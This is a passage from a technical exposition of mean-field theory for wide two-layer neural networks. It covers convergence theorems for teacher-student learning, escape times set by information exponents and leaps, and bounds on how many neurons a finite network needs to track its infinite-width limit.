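This is positive on both sides of α = 0. Neurons that start with a positive overlap travel all the way to w*. Those that start with a negative overlap also move towards w*, but they slow down as they approach α = 0 and never cross it.

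In high dimension, about half the neurons end up at w* and half get stuck near the equator, where their contributions cancel. The student then produces half of the teacher's output, and its loss stops falling at about 0.75, down from 3. Putting every neuron at w* would bring the loss to zero. U is about −3 at w* and zero at the stuck neurons, so more weight at w* would lower the loss. Doubling the output weights of the neurons already there would be enough, but those weights can't grow. The flow therefore converges to a limit that is not a global minimum, even though the initial neurons cover all directions.

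### ReLU networks

Chizat and Bach's theorem does not apply to ordinary ReLU networks, even though ReLU is the standard example of a homogeneous activation. A neuron's contribution aσ(w·x) has a kink at w = 0 whenever a is nonzero, so the gradient flow isn't well defined there. They instead covered a network in which each input weight wⱼ is replaced by its signed square wⱼ|wⱼ| and each output weight is fixed at +1 or −1.

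*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) removed this restriction by choosing the starting point carefully. Under gradient flow, a² and |w|² (with any bias included in w) change at the same rate, −2U, so their difference stays constant. If every neuron starts with |a| no larger than |w|, then |a| never exceeds |w|. This means w can reach zero only if a does too, so the flow avoids the troublesome points.

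Wojtowytsch also replaced the assumption that the neurons converge with the weaker assumption that U has only one limiting shape as training proceeds. U always has at least one. Given a Sard-type condition, the loss reaches its lowest possible value if and only if the limiting shape is unique. A unique limiting shape must be zero, because otherwise the neurons' average squared size would grow exponentially, and a general bound keeps that growth slower than linear. Under the Sard-type condition, training could therefore fail only if U kept changing between different shapes forever.

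The Sard-type condition is a more serious restriction here than it first appeared. Chizat and Bach thought it had no practical importance because the known counterexamples are artificial. Wojtowytsch also calls it purely technical, but proved it only in two dimensions and showed that it may fail in certain cases in eight or more dimensions. The theorem also allows the squared loss only for bounded data, which includes inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere but not the Gaussian inputs common in teacher–student problems.

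### More layers, other activations and attention

With three or more layers, the output is no longer linear in the distribution of first-layer neurons, and the loss is no longer convex in it. *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2020) uses universal approximation instead of convexity. If the first-layer neurons cover all directions, combinations of the functions σ(w·x) can approximate essentially any function of the input. When the weights above them stop moving, the product of the error and a factor from the upper layers is uncorrelated with every one of these functions. The product must then be zero, so the error is zero wherever the factor is nonzero.

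This argument also works for non-convex losses whose derivative is zero only at the minimum. But Nguyen and Pham also assume that the weights converge. They found that in networks with four or more layers, independent random initial weights make the infinite-width limit degenerate, so their theorem for arbitrary depth needs initial weights that are correlated in a special way.

Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, kept a single hidden layer but dropped exact homogeneity. Their proof relies on the fact that a neuron's contribution is always linear in its output weight, whatever the activation. It follows that

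d(a²)/dt = −2U(a, w; ρ)

Suppose a group of neurons stays where U is below −η. Then a² grows by at least 2η per unit of time for each of these neurons, so its average over the network eventually exceeds any bound. This is impossible if the distribution converges in Wasserstein distance. The hard part is to show that, near every non-optimal distribution, U stays negative in some region that neurons cannot leave.

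Petit and colleagues constructed such regions for three kinds of network. One construction covers bounded activations such as the sigmoid and corrects a step in Chizat and Bach's proof. When a sigmoid neuron's weights are very large, changing them further barely affects its output, so its gradient is tiny and a small disturbance could push the neuron out of the region. Petit and colleagues added a condition that prevents this and showed that the condition holds for common bounded activations when the density of the inputs is smooth enough and decays fast enough. Another construction covers activations such as GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU that become homogeneous only for large inputs.

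The remaining construction is for networks with several outputs. The output weight is then a vector, which can rotate during training, possibly away from the directions that lower the loss. The proof also requires that, at every non-optimal distribution, the squared length of the vector version of h has a local maximum that is curved in every direction. Under this condition, the theorem also applies to a single layer of softmax attention with infinitely many heads, if training adjusts the product of each head's key and query matrices directly instead of the two matrices separately.

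All these results still assume convergence, and they add assumptions that are hard to check for a given learning problem. But they allow Gaussian initial weights, which are common in practice and which Chizat and Bach exclude by requiring a bounded starting region.

### What this implies for a finite-width teacher

If the flow converges and the other conditions hold, the infinitely wide student learns the teacher's function perfectly. The theorems do not bound the time this takes or the number of neurons a finite student needs to come close, so they are not polynomial guarantees.

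The proofs also don't imply that the student's neurons match the teacher's. They don't distinguish between distributions with zero loss, which include the ReLU student from the first section, whose neurons differ from the teacher's. Training reaches one of these solutions depending on where it starts, and the proofs don't describe this dependence.

The proofs also do not use the teacher's small size. They apply equally to a teacher with two neurons, a million neurons, or a continuous distribution of neurons. A proof of a polynomial guarantee would have to use specific properties of the teacher to show that enough neurons reach the right directions in a reasonable time, because a teacher that is simple to write down may still be very slow to learn.

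## How long does the infinitely wide network take?

The convergence theorems don't give the training time, but we can calculate it for particular teachers. Without noise, training tends to be slow at the start, when random neurons are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's neurons and the gradient toward them is weak. It can be slow again near the end, when the remaining errors produce only weak corrections.

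### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

How strongly a teacher pulls on a random neuron depends on the shape of the activation function. With Gaussian inputs, the pull can be read off from the Hermite polynomials, a family with one polynomial of each degree:

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, …

Dividing Heⱼ by √(j!) gives the normalised polynomial hⱼ, whose square averages one when z is standard Gaussian. Any activation function with a finite mean square is a weighted sum c₀ + c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + …. The expansion is useful because, for vectors w and v of length one,

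E[hᵢ(w·x) hⱼ(v·x)] = (w·v)ʲ if i = j, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the teacher is a single neuron w* with the same activation as the student. The correlation between a student neuron and the teacher is c₀² + c₁²α + c₂²α² + …, where α = w·w* is the neuron's alignment with the teacher. In 10,000 dimensions, α is about 0.01 for a random neuron, so α² is about 10⁻⁴ and α⁴ is about 10⁻⁸. Early in training, only the lowest power of α in the sum matters.

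That power is the information exponent, k*. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defined it as the degree of the first nonzero term in the expansion of the population loss in powers of α around zero, excluding the constant term, which doesn't affect the gradient. ReLU has c₁ = ½, so its exponent is 1. The absolute value |z| is even, so it has no first-degree term and its exponent is 2. The exponent of z³ − 3z is 3.

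### A fourth-degree teacher in full

Let the teacher's and the student's activation both be h₄(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24. The student's output is an average over neurons of length one, which start spread uniformly over the sphere. Since h₄ is even, a neuron at −w* does the same job as one at w*, and we can take α to be positive. The first variation of the loss, which each neuron descends, is

U(w; ρ) = ∫ (w·w′)⁴ ρ(dw′) − α⁴

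At the start, the integral is the same for every w, so the other students exert no net push. The slope of −α⁴ pulls the neuron towards w* with strength 4α³. Only the part of this pull that runs along the sphere can move the neuron, which adds a factor of 1 − α²:

dα/dt = 4α³(1 − α²)

While α is small, this is nearly dα/dt = 4α³, which is the same as saying that 1/α² falls by 8 per unit of time. A typical neuron starts at α = 1/√d, where 1/α² = d, so it escapes from the region near the equator (α = 0) after a time of about d/8. For d = 10,000, that is 1,250 units. Almost all of this time goes on the first small gains:

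| Alignment α | Time at which the neuron reaches it (d = 10,000) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 938 |
| 0.05 | 1,200 |
| 0.10 | 1,238 |
| 0.50 | 1,250.5 |
| 0.99 | 1,251.5 |

Three quarters of the wait passes while the alignment doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. The journey from 0.5 to 0.99 takes one unit. (The table uses the early-time equation throughout, as if no other neuron had arrived yet.)

Time here is measured in mean-field units, so making the network wider can't shorten the delay. The delay comes from the shape of the loss near the equator.

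### Why exponents 1 and 2 are so much faster

For an activation hⱼ of any degree j, the same steps give dα/dt = jαʲ⁻¹(1 − α²) at the start of training. A neuron that starts at α = 1/√d then needs the following times to reach α = ½:

| Exponent k* | Escape time | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.5 |
| 2 | about ¼ log d | 2 |
| 3 | about √d/3 | 33 |
| 4 | about d/8 | 1,250 |
| 5 | about d^1.5/15 | 67,000 |
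| 6 | about d²/24 | 4.2 million |

From k* = 3 upwards, the escape time is about d^((k*−2)/2) divided by k*(k* − 2).

With exponent 1, the pull doesn't depend on the alignment, so a neuron on the equator starts moving away at full speed. With exponent 2, the pull is proportional to α, so the alignment grows by a constant factor per unit of time. It has to grow by a factor of about √d, which takes time logarithmic in d. With higher exponents, the pull shrinks faster than α. The relative growth rate is k*α^(k*−2), which starts at k*/d^((k*−2)/2), and the escape time is roughly the inverse of that initial rate.

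Glasgow and colleagues proved a bound of this form for the infinitely wide network when the teacher has one neuron, whose activation is an even polynomial with nonnegative Hermite coefficients and an exponent k* of at least 4. For any fixed target error and large enough d, the time grows no faster than d^((k*−2)/2). They left out exponent 2 because the neurons behave differently in that case. With exponent 2, a neuron that starts ten times closer to the equator than another escapes only about 1.2 time units later, so all the neurons leave at nearly the same time. With exponent 4, the closer neuron takes a hundred times as long as the other to escape.

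For any fixed exponent, then, the time is polynomial in d, but no single power of d covers all exponents.

Stochastic training needs many more steps than one would expect from these times, because each step adds noise. Suppose one-pass stochastic gradient descent takes n steps of size η to cover a time T, so ηn = T. Each step shifts a neuron's alignment by a random amount of order η, and over n steps these shifts add up to about η√n, or T/√n. This noise stays below the starting alignment of 1/√d only if n exceeds about T²d. For T = d^((k*−2)/2), this threshold is d^(k*−1), which is 10¹² examples when k* = 4 and d = 10,000.

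Ben Arous and colleagues made this rigorous for a single trained vector. Up to logarithmic factors, training it takes on the order of d examples when the exponent k* is 1 or 2, and d^(k*−1) when k* is 3 or more. They proved that with fewer examples the alignment stays near zero. When k* is 2 or more, the initial search uses nearly all the data. The descent that follows takes at most on the order of d steps.

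### Teachers with several directions

When the teacher depends on several directions, finding one of them can make the others easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of inputs whose entries are +1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three unknown entries among the input's d entries. Any linear method, including the lazy regime's fixed kernel, needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. A mean-field network can learn the second function with a number of examples proportional to d, but it cannot learn the first with that many. In the second function, z₁ on its own correlates with the output, so neurons become sensitive to it first. After that, the term z₁z₂ acts on them like a first-degree term in z₂, and then z₁z₂z₃ acts like one in z₃.

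The leap exponent, or leap, is the largest number of new variables that any term of the function introduces, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. It is 3 for z₁z₂z₃ and 1 for the sum. With Gaussian inputs, one expands the function in Hermite polynomials and counts each new variable as many times as its degree, so He₄(z₁) has leap 4. For a teacher with one direction, the leap is therefore the information exponent.

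Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced this measure in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). They conjectured that, for all but a negligible set of functions, one-pass training takes d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1, up to logarithmic factors. They proved it for a restricted class of functions and a modified algorithm that trains the layers one after the other. In a simulation with 300 neurons and 100 input dimensions, they used ordinary training to fit a function with terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14. The network learned the terms one at a time, and the loss stayed nearly flat before each drop. Each plateau is a saddle where the network has fitted the earlier terms and has almost no gradient towards the next.

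The leap also explains the behaviour of the two ReLU neurons in Li and colleagues' experiments. For the teacher σ(z₁) + σ(z₂), the leap is 1 in the coordinates z₁ and z₂, because each variable has a first-degree term. But these two terms add up to a multiple of p = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and q = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 first appears at degree two, so the leap is 2 in the rotated coordinates p and q. Training from a rotationally symmetric start does not depend on the choice between these coordinates, so the larger leap determines the time. The students therefore turn first towards the midline, the direction of p, and separate only after a pause. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that, for Gaussian inputs, a version of the leap that allows for rotations gives the right times without exceptions.

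By the same argument, a ReLU teacher with positive output weights never has a leap above 2, because its second-degree part involves every direction that its neurons span. The search for those directions should then be quick, though the student can still get stuck in a spurious local minimum afterwards. With negative output weights the second-degree part can vanish. Consider

|z₁| + |z₂| − |p| − |q|

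Since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z), this is a teacher with eight ReLU neurons. It has no first-degree part because it is even, and no second-degree part because z₁² + z₂² = p² + q². The lowest-degree pull on a random neuron is therefore at degree four and is again of order d^(−3/2), so neurons of fixed length need a time of order d to escape. For any even j, the same construction with 2j neurons, spread evenly in the plane with alternating signs, removes every pull below degree j. So a ReLU teacher's search time can also grow as a power of d that increases with its number of neurons.

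### Waiting for the last neurons

A typical neuron in the fourth-degree example escapes after d/8 units of time, but the loss falls only as fast as neurons reach the teacher. When a share r of them has arrived, the student produces about r times the right output. The repulsion from these neurons then cancels the same share of the teacher's pull, which multiplies the speed of the neurons that have not yet escaped by 1 − r. Crossing to the teacher takes much less time than escaping, so few neurons are in transit at any moment, which keeps the calculation simple.

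The last neurons to escape are those that started very close to the equator. In units of 1/√d, the starting alignment approximately follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so when c is small, a fraction of about 0.8c of the neurons start with an alignment below c in magnitude. At full pull, a neuron that starts at c would need time d/(8c²) to escape. But by the time that neuron escapes, the pull has fallen to about 0.8c of its original strength, so the actual time grows like d/c³. The remaining error is proportional to c, so halving it takes eight times as long.

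For d = 10,000, half of the neurons have arrived after about 4,100 units of time, when the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125. Nine tenths have arrived after about 530,000 units, when the loss is 0.005. Glasgow and colleagues' bound has the same dependence, since it limits the time to reduce the root-mean-square error to δ to at most order d^((k*−2)/2)/δ^(k*−1), which is d/δ³ for exponent 4. The bound is still polynomial in 1/δ.

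The long tail comes partly from fixing the neurons' lengths and output weights, since neurons that could grow would make up for the missing ones.

### Rates for smooth teachers

Until 2026 there was no comparable rate for a teacher whose neurons form a continuous distribution, even for a student that starts close to it. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, proved one for ReLU networks with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Their neurons can change both direction and size. With d input coordinates, the loss satisfies

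L(t) ≤ L(0) · (1 + t/C)^(−p), with p = 1 + 2(γ + 1)/d

Here γ is the number of derivatives that the student's starting density has, in the sense that their squares have finite integrals. The theorem requires γ to be at least d/2 and the teacher's density to have one derivative more. (It also assumes that d is even, for convenience.)

The exponent p depends on smoothness relative to dimension. In 10 dimensions, the theorem requires at least five derivatives, which give p = 2.2, while 20 derivatives give 5.2. In 100 dimensions, it requires at least 50 derivatives, which give 2.02, and reaching 5.2 takes 209. The exponent is always above 2, the decay rate that Glasgow and Bruna require to carry a mean-field guarantee over to finite networks.

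Smoothness matters because a ReLU network's output is insensitive to fine detail in the distribution of its neurons. Shifting some neurons slightly to the left and their neighbours slightly to the right hardly changes the output, so there is little gradient to undo the shift. Chizat and colleagues show this in a simpler model on a torus, where the kernel has the same regularity as the ReLU kernel. When the target is uniform, a ripple of frequency n in d dimensions dies out at a rate proportional to n⁻ᵈ. In 10 dimensions, a ripple of twice the frequency lasts about a thousand times as long. A smooth density contains little fine detail, which limits the total error left at time t. They also show that no better power of t is possible in this model for a given smoothness.

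Finite-width teachers fall outside the theorem for two reasons. A finite-width teacher is an atomic measure, so it has no density, while the theorem requires a density with more than d/2 derivatives. The theorem also requires both densities to stay above some positive constant in every direction, but a teacher with k neurons has no mass in almost all directions. One could blur each teacher neuron into a narrow smooth bump and add a thin uniform background, but the constant C depends on the derivatives and on the lower bound. As the bumps narrow, the derivatives grow without limit, and as the background thins, the lower bound approaches zero.

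The result is also local, since it requires the student's initial loss to be below a threshold that depends on the same quantities. The theorem doesn't establish how C or the threshold changes with d. In simulations with two input coordinates and 800 neurons each for teacher and student, every run from a uniform start converged, at a slightly better rate than predicted. But two dimensions are too few to show how the time grows with d.

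### Polynomial time with unlimited neurons

Well before these results, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, had proved a polynomial time bound that needs neither a smooth teacher nor a good starting point. They modified the flow by continually removing a tiny share of the neurons and replacing them with new ones in uniformly random directions:

∂ρₜ/∂t = −∇·(ρₜ v) − sρₜ + sμ

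Here s is the replacement rate and μ is the uniform distribution on the unit sphere in (a, w)-space. The loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights. As in Chizat and Bach's theorem, a neuron's contribution must be homogeneous and differentiable, which rules out plain ReLU. Provided a solution to the equation exists, the loss comes within ε of its lowest possible value at some time before

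(d²/ε⁴) · poly(log(1/ε), n, L(0) − L*)

In this expression, n is the number of training examples, L* is the lowest possible loss, and "poly" stands for some fixed polynomial. The expression omits the problem's smoothness constants. Under slightly stronger smoothness assumptions, the number of discrete steps is also polynomial.

The proof makes Chizat and Bach's escape argument quantitative. Whenever the loss is too high, either the ordinary flow is reducing it quickly or adding neurons in some direction would reduce it. In the second case, the random replacements guarantee a minimum share of neurons near that direction, and this share then grows exponentially.

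The growth takes a time of only about log(1/s), so s can be extremely small. Wei and colleagues set it to

s = exp(−d · log(1/ε) · poly(n, L(0) − L*))

If the polynomial factor is one, s is εᵈ. The delay log(1/s) is then only d·log(1/ε), so the total time stays polynomial. But for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, s is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Over d²/ε⁴ = 10⁸ units of time, a network with fewer than about 10⁹² neurons would replace less than one neuron on average. A network of polynomial width would in effect be running the unmodified flow, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

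Every step updates every neuron, so the computation needed for training grows with both the width and the number of steps, and the result does not guarantee that training takes polynomial time.

In the fourth-degree example, we can easily solve the equation for the neurons' density directly, without simulating the neurons, because symmetry reduces the whole distribution to the single number α. But computing α requires knowing w*, which training is supposed to find. Without such a shortcut, we have to represent a general density in d dimensions, and a grid for that also needs exponentially many points.

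## How many neurons does a real network need to follow the infinite one?

Nobody can train an infinite network, so a guarantee about one is useful only if it carries over to a network of m neurons drawn at random from the starting distribution ρ₀. Before training, the outputs of the two networks differ by about 1/√m. This gap can grow during training, and the number of neurons a real network needs depends on how fast the gap grows.

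### Propagation of chaos

"Chaos" is a term from the kinetic theory of gases, where it means that the particles are statistically independent. The neurons of a finite network start out independent, then interact through the network's output. Propagation of chaos means that they stay approximately independent, so at any later time t their distribution approaches ρₜ as m goes to infinity.

That limit does not give the number of neurons a real network needs. A polynomial guarantee requires a bound on the gap between the finite and infinite networks for a given m, d and t. One can bound either the difference between their outputs, which are all the loss depends on, or how far individual neurons stray from their infinite-width counterparts. Glasgow and colleagues bound how far the neurons stray, which also bounds the difference in outputs.

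To measure how far a neuron has strayed, we need to know where it would have gone in the infinite network. The proof therefore gives each neuron wᵢ an imaginary twin uᵢ, which starts at the same point:

dwᵢ/dt = v(wᵢ; ρ̂ₜ) and duᵢ/dt = v(uᵢ; ρₜ)

Here ρ̂ₜ is the distribution of the m real neurons. The twins don't interact, so they remain independent draws from ρₜ. A network built from them is the "evolve, then sample" network described earlier, and its output stays within about 1/√m of the infinite network's. The rest of the gap comes from the displacements Δᵢ = wᵢ − uᵢ. If the activation function is smooth, this part is at most a constant times the average length of the Δᵢ. That average starts at zero, so the bound depends on how fast it grows.

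### The Grönwall bound

A neuron and its twin drift apart for two reasons. Once their positions differ, their velocities differ too, even if the neurons around them are the same. The neurons around them also differ, partly because m neurons only approximate ρₜ and partly because the other real neurons have drifted from their own twins.

Suppose that displacements of average length Δ change the velocities by at most LΔ on average. The constant L measures how sharply velocities vary from place to place. As Glasgow and colleagues show in their slides, it follows that

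dΔ/dt ≤ LΔ + c/√m

where c/√m is the error from having only m neurons. The worst case is equality, which gives

Δ(T) ≤ (c/L)(e^(LT) − 1)/√m

This step uses Grönwall's inequality and gives an error of order exp(LT)/√m. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) proved the standard bound of this kind in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*. Earlier bounds required many more neurons than there are parameters in each neuron. Their bound removed this dependence on dimension and also covered unbounded activations, but it still grows exponentially with time.

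The escape times from the previous section show what this exponential costs. The table gives the width that keeps exp(LT)/√m below 0.1 when d = 10,000 and L = 1:

| Exponent k* | Escape time T | Width required by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 270 |
| 2 | 2 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 33 | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 1,250 | about 10^1,088 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because L is above 2 in the fourth-degree example, which would at least double the exponent in the last row.

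The bound works well when training is short. If T is of order log d, exp(LT) is a power of d, so the required width is polynomial in d. Mahankali and colleagues' guarantee uses a refined version of this argument. When the exponent is 3 or more, T is a power of d, so the required width is exponential in that power of d.

### Why the bound is too pessimistic

The Grönwall bound applies the largest rate of separation to every neuron at every moment. In the fourth-degree example, neurons separate quickly only during the few time units they take to cross from the equator to the teacher. They hardly move for most of the 1,250 time units.

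Suppose a small disturbance puts a neuron slightly ahead of its twin when their alignment with the teacher, α, is about 0.01. While few other neurons have arrived, a neuron's speed depends only on α, so the two follow the same path with a fixed time lag. The gap between them is this lag multiplied by their current speed. The speed starts at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and never exceeds 0.75, so the gap can grow by a factor of at most about 190,000, no matter how much time passes, whereas the Grönwall bound allows for a factor of e^1250.

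Glasgow and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their single-neuron problems, the rate at which nearby neurons separate is at most a constant times their speed divided by their alignment. They call this property self-concordance, and *Mean-field analysis of polynomial-width two-layer neural network beyond finite time horizon* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025), the conference version of the same paper, gives it as the reason that polynomially many neurons are enough. For exponent k, it limits the growth of a displacement between times s and t to a factor of order

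(αₜ/αₛ)^(k−1)

For a typical neuron, this is at most d^((k−1)/2), or a million when k = 4 and d = 10,000.

A neuron that starts much closer to the equator could have a far larger growth factor, because its αₛ is tiny. But its alignment takes a time of order 1/αₛ^(k−2) to double, so it can double within a time t only if αₛ is at least of order t^(−1/(k−2)). Whether or not the alignment doubles in that time, the growth factor is at most of order t^((k−1)/(k−2)).

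This argument works only when k is above 2. When k = 2, displacements near the equator grow exponentially from the start, so a neuron that starts within e^(−T) of the equator is still near it at time T. Such neurons are extremely rare, and Glasgow and colleagues think a proof could leave them out.

### How neurons pass errors to one another

So far, the argument has followed one neuron at a time, as if the others made no errors. The full equation for the displacements is

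dΔᵢ/dt = DᵢΔᵢ − (1/m)[Hᵢ₁Δ₁ + … + HᵢₘΔₘ] + εᵢ

The matrix Dᵢ is the local Hessian, which describes how a neuron's velocity changes with its own position. In directions where U, the landscape the neuron descends, curves downwards, Dᵢ is positive and pushes the neuron and its twin apart. It brings them back together in directions where U curves upwards. The interaction Hessian Hᵢⱼ describes how neuron i's velocity changes when neuron j moves. The last term, εᵢ, contains terms quadratic in the displacements and the errors from using m neurons and n training examples. These errors are of order 1/√m and 1/√n, up to factors of d and logarithms.

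On its own, the interaction term would help, because training corrects any change that the displaced neurons together make to the network's output, and the mean squared displacement cannot increase. But combined with the local term, it could let errors compound. Suppose one neuron escapes from the equator and amplifies its displacement 100,000 times. Through the interaction term, it shifts a second neuron by a thousandth of that amount. When the second neuron escapes later, it amplifies this shift 100,000 times and disturbs a third. The error would then grow a hundredfold from each neuron to the next. Over a training time that is polynomial in d, this could happen very many times, making the total growth exponential even though no single neuron amplifies a displacement by more than a polynomial factor.

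Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by averaging. Before neurons reach the teacher, they point in widely scattered directions, so they barely influence one another. For exponent k, the influence between typical neurons is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), which cancels the amplification factor of d^((k−1)/2). Only neurons in the middle of crossing then contribute appreciably. Escapes are spread over the whole training time T and each crossing is short, so only about 1/T of the neurons are crossing at any moment. The errors passed on during training therefore add up to a bounded amount.

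Once neurons have gathered at the teacher, their influence on one another is no longer small. The proof then relies on U being bowl-shaped around the teacher neuron, which pulls a displaced neuron back. But the bowl becomes shallower as the loss falls, so the proof must also show that interactions between the gathered neurons are harmless.

The average displacement can increase even here. If 10% of the neurons at a teacher neuron are displaced in one direction, training corrects the output by pushing all of them the other way, which displaces the remaining 90%. The mean *squared* displacement does not increase, but it gives too much weight to the few neurons with very large displacements. Glasgow and colleagues instead track the average displacement plus a measure of how far the neurons have shifted collectively, which falls quickly enough to offset any rise in the average.

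### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem, which covers teachers with several neurons, shows that a width polynomial in d and T is enough to follow the infinite network up to time T. It assumes stability, meaning that no neuron amplifies a displacement by more than a polynomial factor and that the influence neurons pass on is at most of order 1/T on average. It also assumes local strong convexity, meaning that near each teacher neuron, U curves upwards in every direction by at least a constant times the root-mean-square error. Without local strong convexity, the best bound the method gives grows like exp(√T), which is smaller than exp(T) but not polynomial.

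Local strong convexity is possible only if the teacher is an atomic measure. A finite-width teacher meets this condition if the student has the same activation function. If the activation functions differ, the student may need a continuous distribution of neurons to reproduce the target, and the theorem does not apply.

The symmetry assumption is more restrictive. For any two teacher neurons, some rotation must map one to the other while leaving the problem unchanged. This holds for any number of perpendicular neurons with equal masses, for two equal neurons at any angle, and for a ring of evenly spaced neurons. It fails, for example, for three neurons in general position.

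Glasgow and colleagues believe that the symmetry assumption is an artefact of their proof and that some polynomial limit on amplification is unavoidable. They could not tell whether the condition on average influence is necessary. All the conditions concern the infinite network, so applying the theorem to a new teacher requires first solving, or at least bounding, the mean-field equation.

### The numbers in the theorem

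Glasgow and colleagues checked the conditions for the same single-neuron teachers as in their bound on the training time, which have an exponent k* of at least 4. Fix a target δ for the root-mean-square error and let d be large enough. With high probability, a network with

m ≥ d^(13k*) neurons and n ≥ d^(11k*) training examples

has a mean squared error of order δ² by the time the infinite network's is δ². They knew of only one earlier result that linked a polynomial-width network to its infinite limit over a time polynomial in d, and it concerned a specialised architecture with a bottleneck.

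For d = 100 and k* = 4, the theorem requires 100⁵², or 10¹⁰⁴, neurons and 10⁸⁸ examples. Both numbers exceed the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For k* = 4, the required width, d⁵², is larger than 2ᵈ until d reaches about 460.

The exponent 13 comes more from the method of proof than from the learning problem. The proof requires m to exceed the product of d⁴, the tenth power of the worst-case amplification, and the sixth power of the training time. Each power allows for error at some step, and nobody has shown that a network needs anything like this many neurons. The theorem shows that a width polynomial in d is enough, whereas the Grönwall bound gave an exponential one.

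The theorem's guarantee is not fully polynomial, because the proof treats δ as a constant and its bound on the amplification contains a factor of the form exp(C/δ). This factor does not matter for a fixed accuracy, but the theorem does not show that the required width grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks. The theorem also concerns gradient flow, so it does not bound the number of discrete training steps.

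There is still a provable advantage over lazy training when the degree of the activation polynomial is much larger than k*, the lowest degree present. With a very wide network, the lazy regime needs a number of examples that grows as a power of d set by the polynomial's degree, whereas here the power depends on k*.

### Simulations

Simulated networks follow the limit at far smaller widths. Glasgow and colleagues trained networks with between 4,096 and 32,768 neurons and used a network with 65,536 neurons to approximate the infinite one. Each smaller network started with a subset of the largest network's neurons and saw the same training data in the same batches, so they could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the largest network, using that counterpart as its twin.

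In all six problems the researchers tried, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks fell at least as fast as 1/m, starting from the smallest width. For the fourth-degree teacher in 32 dimensions, the theorem's formula would require about 2 × 10⁷⁸ neurons. The difference in outputs also shrank almost steadily during training, which surprised the researchers. The neurons kept drifting away from their counterparts, and their squared average displacement grew roughly linearly in time, but it also fell like 1/m as the width increased.

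The simulations were designed to find a target for which propagation of chaos fails, but none did. Several of the problems violate the theorem's assumptions. In one, the teacher's neurons are spread continuously around a circle, so there is no local strong convexity. In another, the target mixes Hermite polynomials in different proportions from the student's activation. In a third, the target is a staircase-like function of four ±1 inputs, which violates the condition on average influence. The smaller networks followed the largest one on every problem.

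This is good evidence that the assumptions are stronger than necessary, but it doesn't show how the required width depends on the dimension d, because the experiments did not vary d systematically. The experiments also use a finite network in place of the infinite one, and half of its neurons start in the same positions as those of the largest network compared with it, so the measured differences may be smaller than the true ones.

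### A bound that holds for all time

Glasgow and Bruna took a different approach, which does not require an atomic teacher, symmetry or a bowl-shaped landscape. Their starting point is that U depends on the student's error f − g. As the error shrinks, U flattens everywhere, and so does its curvature. The local Hessian is therefore at most C√Lₜ, where Lₜ is the infinite network's loss at time t and C depends on the smoothness of the activation and the data. (They define the loss without the factor ½, so √Lₜ is the root-mean-square error.)

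The interaction term cannot increase the mean squared displacement, so displacements grow at a relative rate of at most C√Lₜ. Over the whole of training, the growth factor is at most

exp(C ∫ √Lₜ dt)

The exponent in the Grönwall bound was LT, which grows throughout training. Here the exponent stays bounded if the loss falls fast enough. If Lₜ falls like t^(−c), then √Lₜ falls like t^(−c/2), and its integral is finite when c > 2. If the integral is at most of order log d, the growth factor is at most a power of d.

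Even with a limited growth factor, the sampling error keeps adding new displacements, which could add up to t/√m after a time t. Glasgow and Bruna show that neurons can drift arbitrarily far from their twins, but only in directions that barely affect the output. Let λ measure how strongly movement in some direction changes the output. The sampling error acts on the neurons through the output, so its push in that direction is at most about √(λ/m). The drift levels off at 1/√(λm), where the interaction term balances the push. The squared change in output is then λ × 1/(λm), which is 1/m for any λ.

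This holds until a time of about m^(1/6), after which the quadratic terms could become too large to control. From then on the proof uses the fact that the finite network's loss can't rise. Both networks are already close to the target by that time, so they must stay close to each other. When the loss falls like t^(−c), the final bound on the squared gap between the outputs, valid for all times at once, is

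poly(d) · m^(−min(1, c/6))

If c is 6 or more, the gap shrinks like 1/m, as it does for a fresh random sample of neurons. With c = 3, it shrinks like 1/√m. Earlier bounds of this type let the width go to infinity before the time did, so they did not apply to a network of any particular finite width.

The November 2026 version of the paper extends the bound to finite samples and discrete steps. If the infinite network's loss falls faster than t^(−2), after an initial delay of at most order log d, then the numbers of neurons, examples and gradient descent steps needed to reach loss ε are at most polynomial in d and 1/ε. This guarantee depends on a decay rate that must be proved separately for each teacher.

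The local decay rate that Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved for smooth teachers is fast enough for Glasgow and Bruna's theorem, but the two results cannot yet be combined. The decay rate was proved for ReLU neurons that can change length. Glasgow and Bruna require a smooth activation in that setting, because the gradients of ReLU neurons become unstable near zero length.

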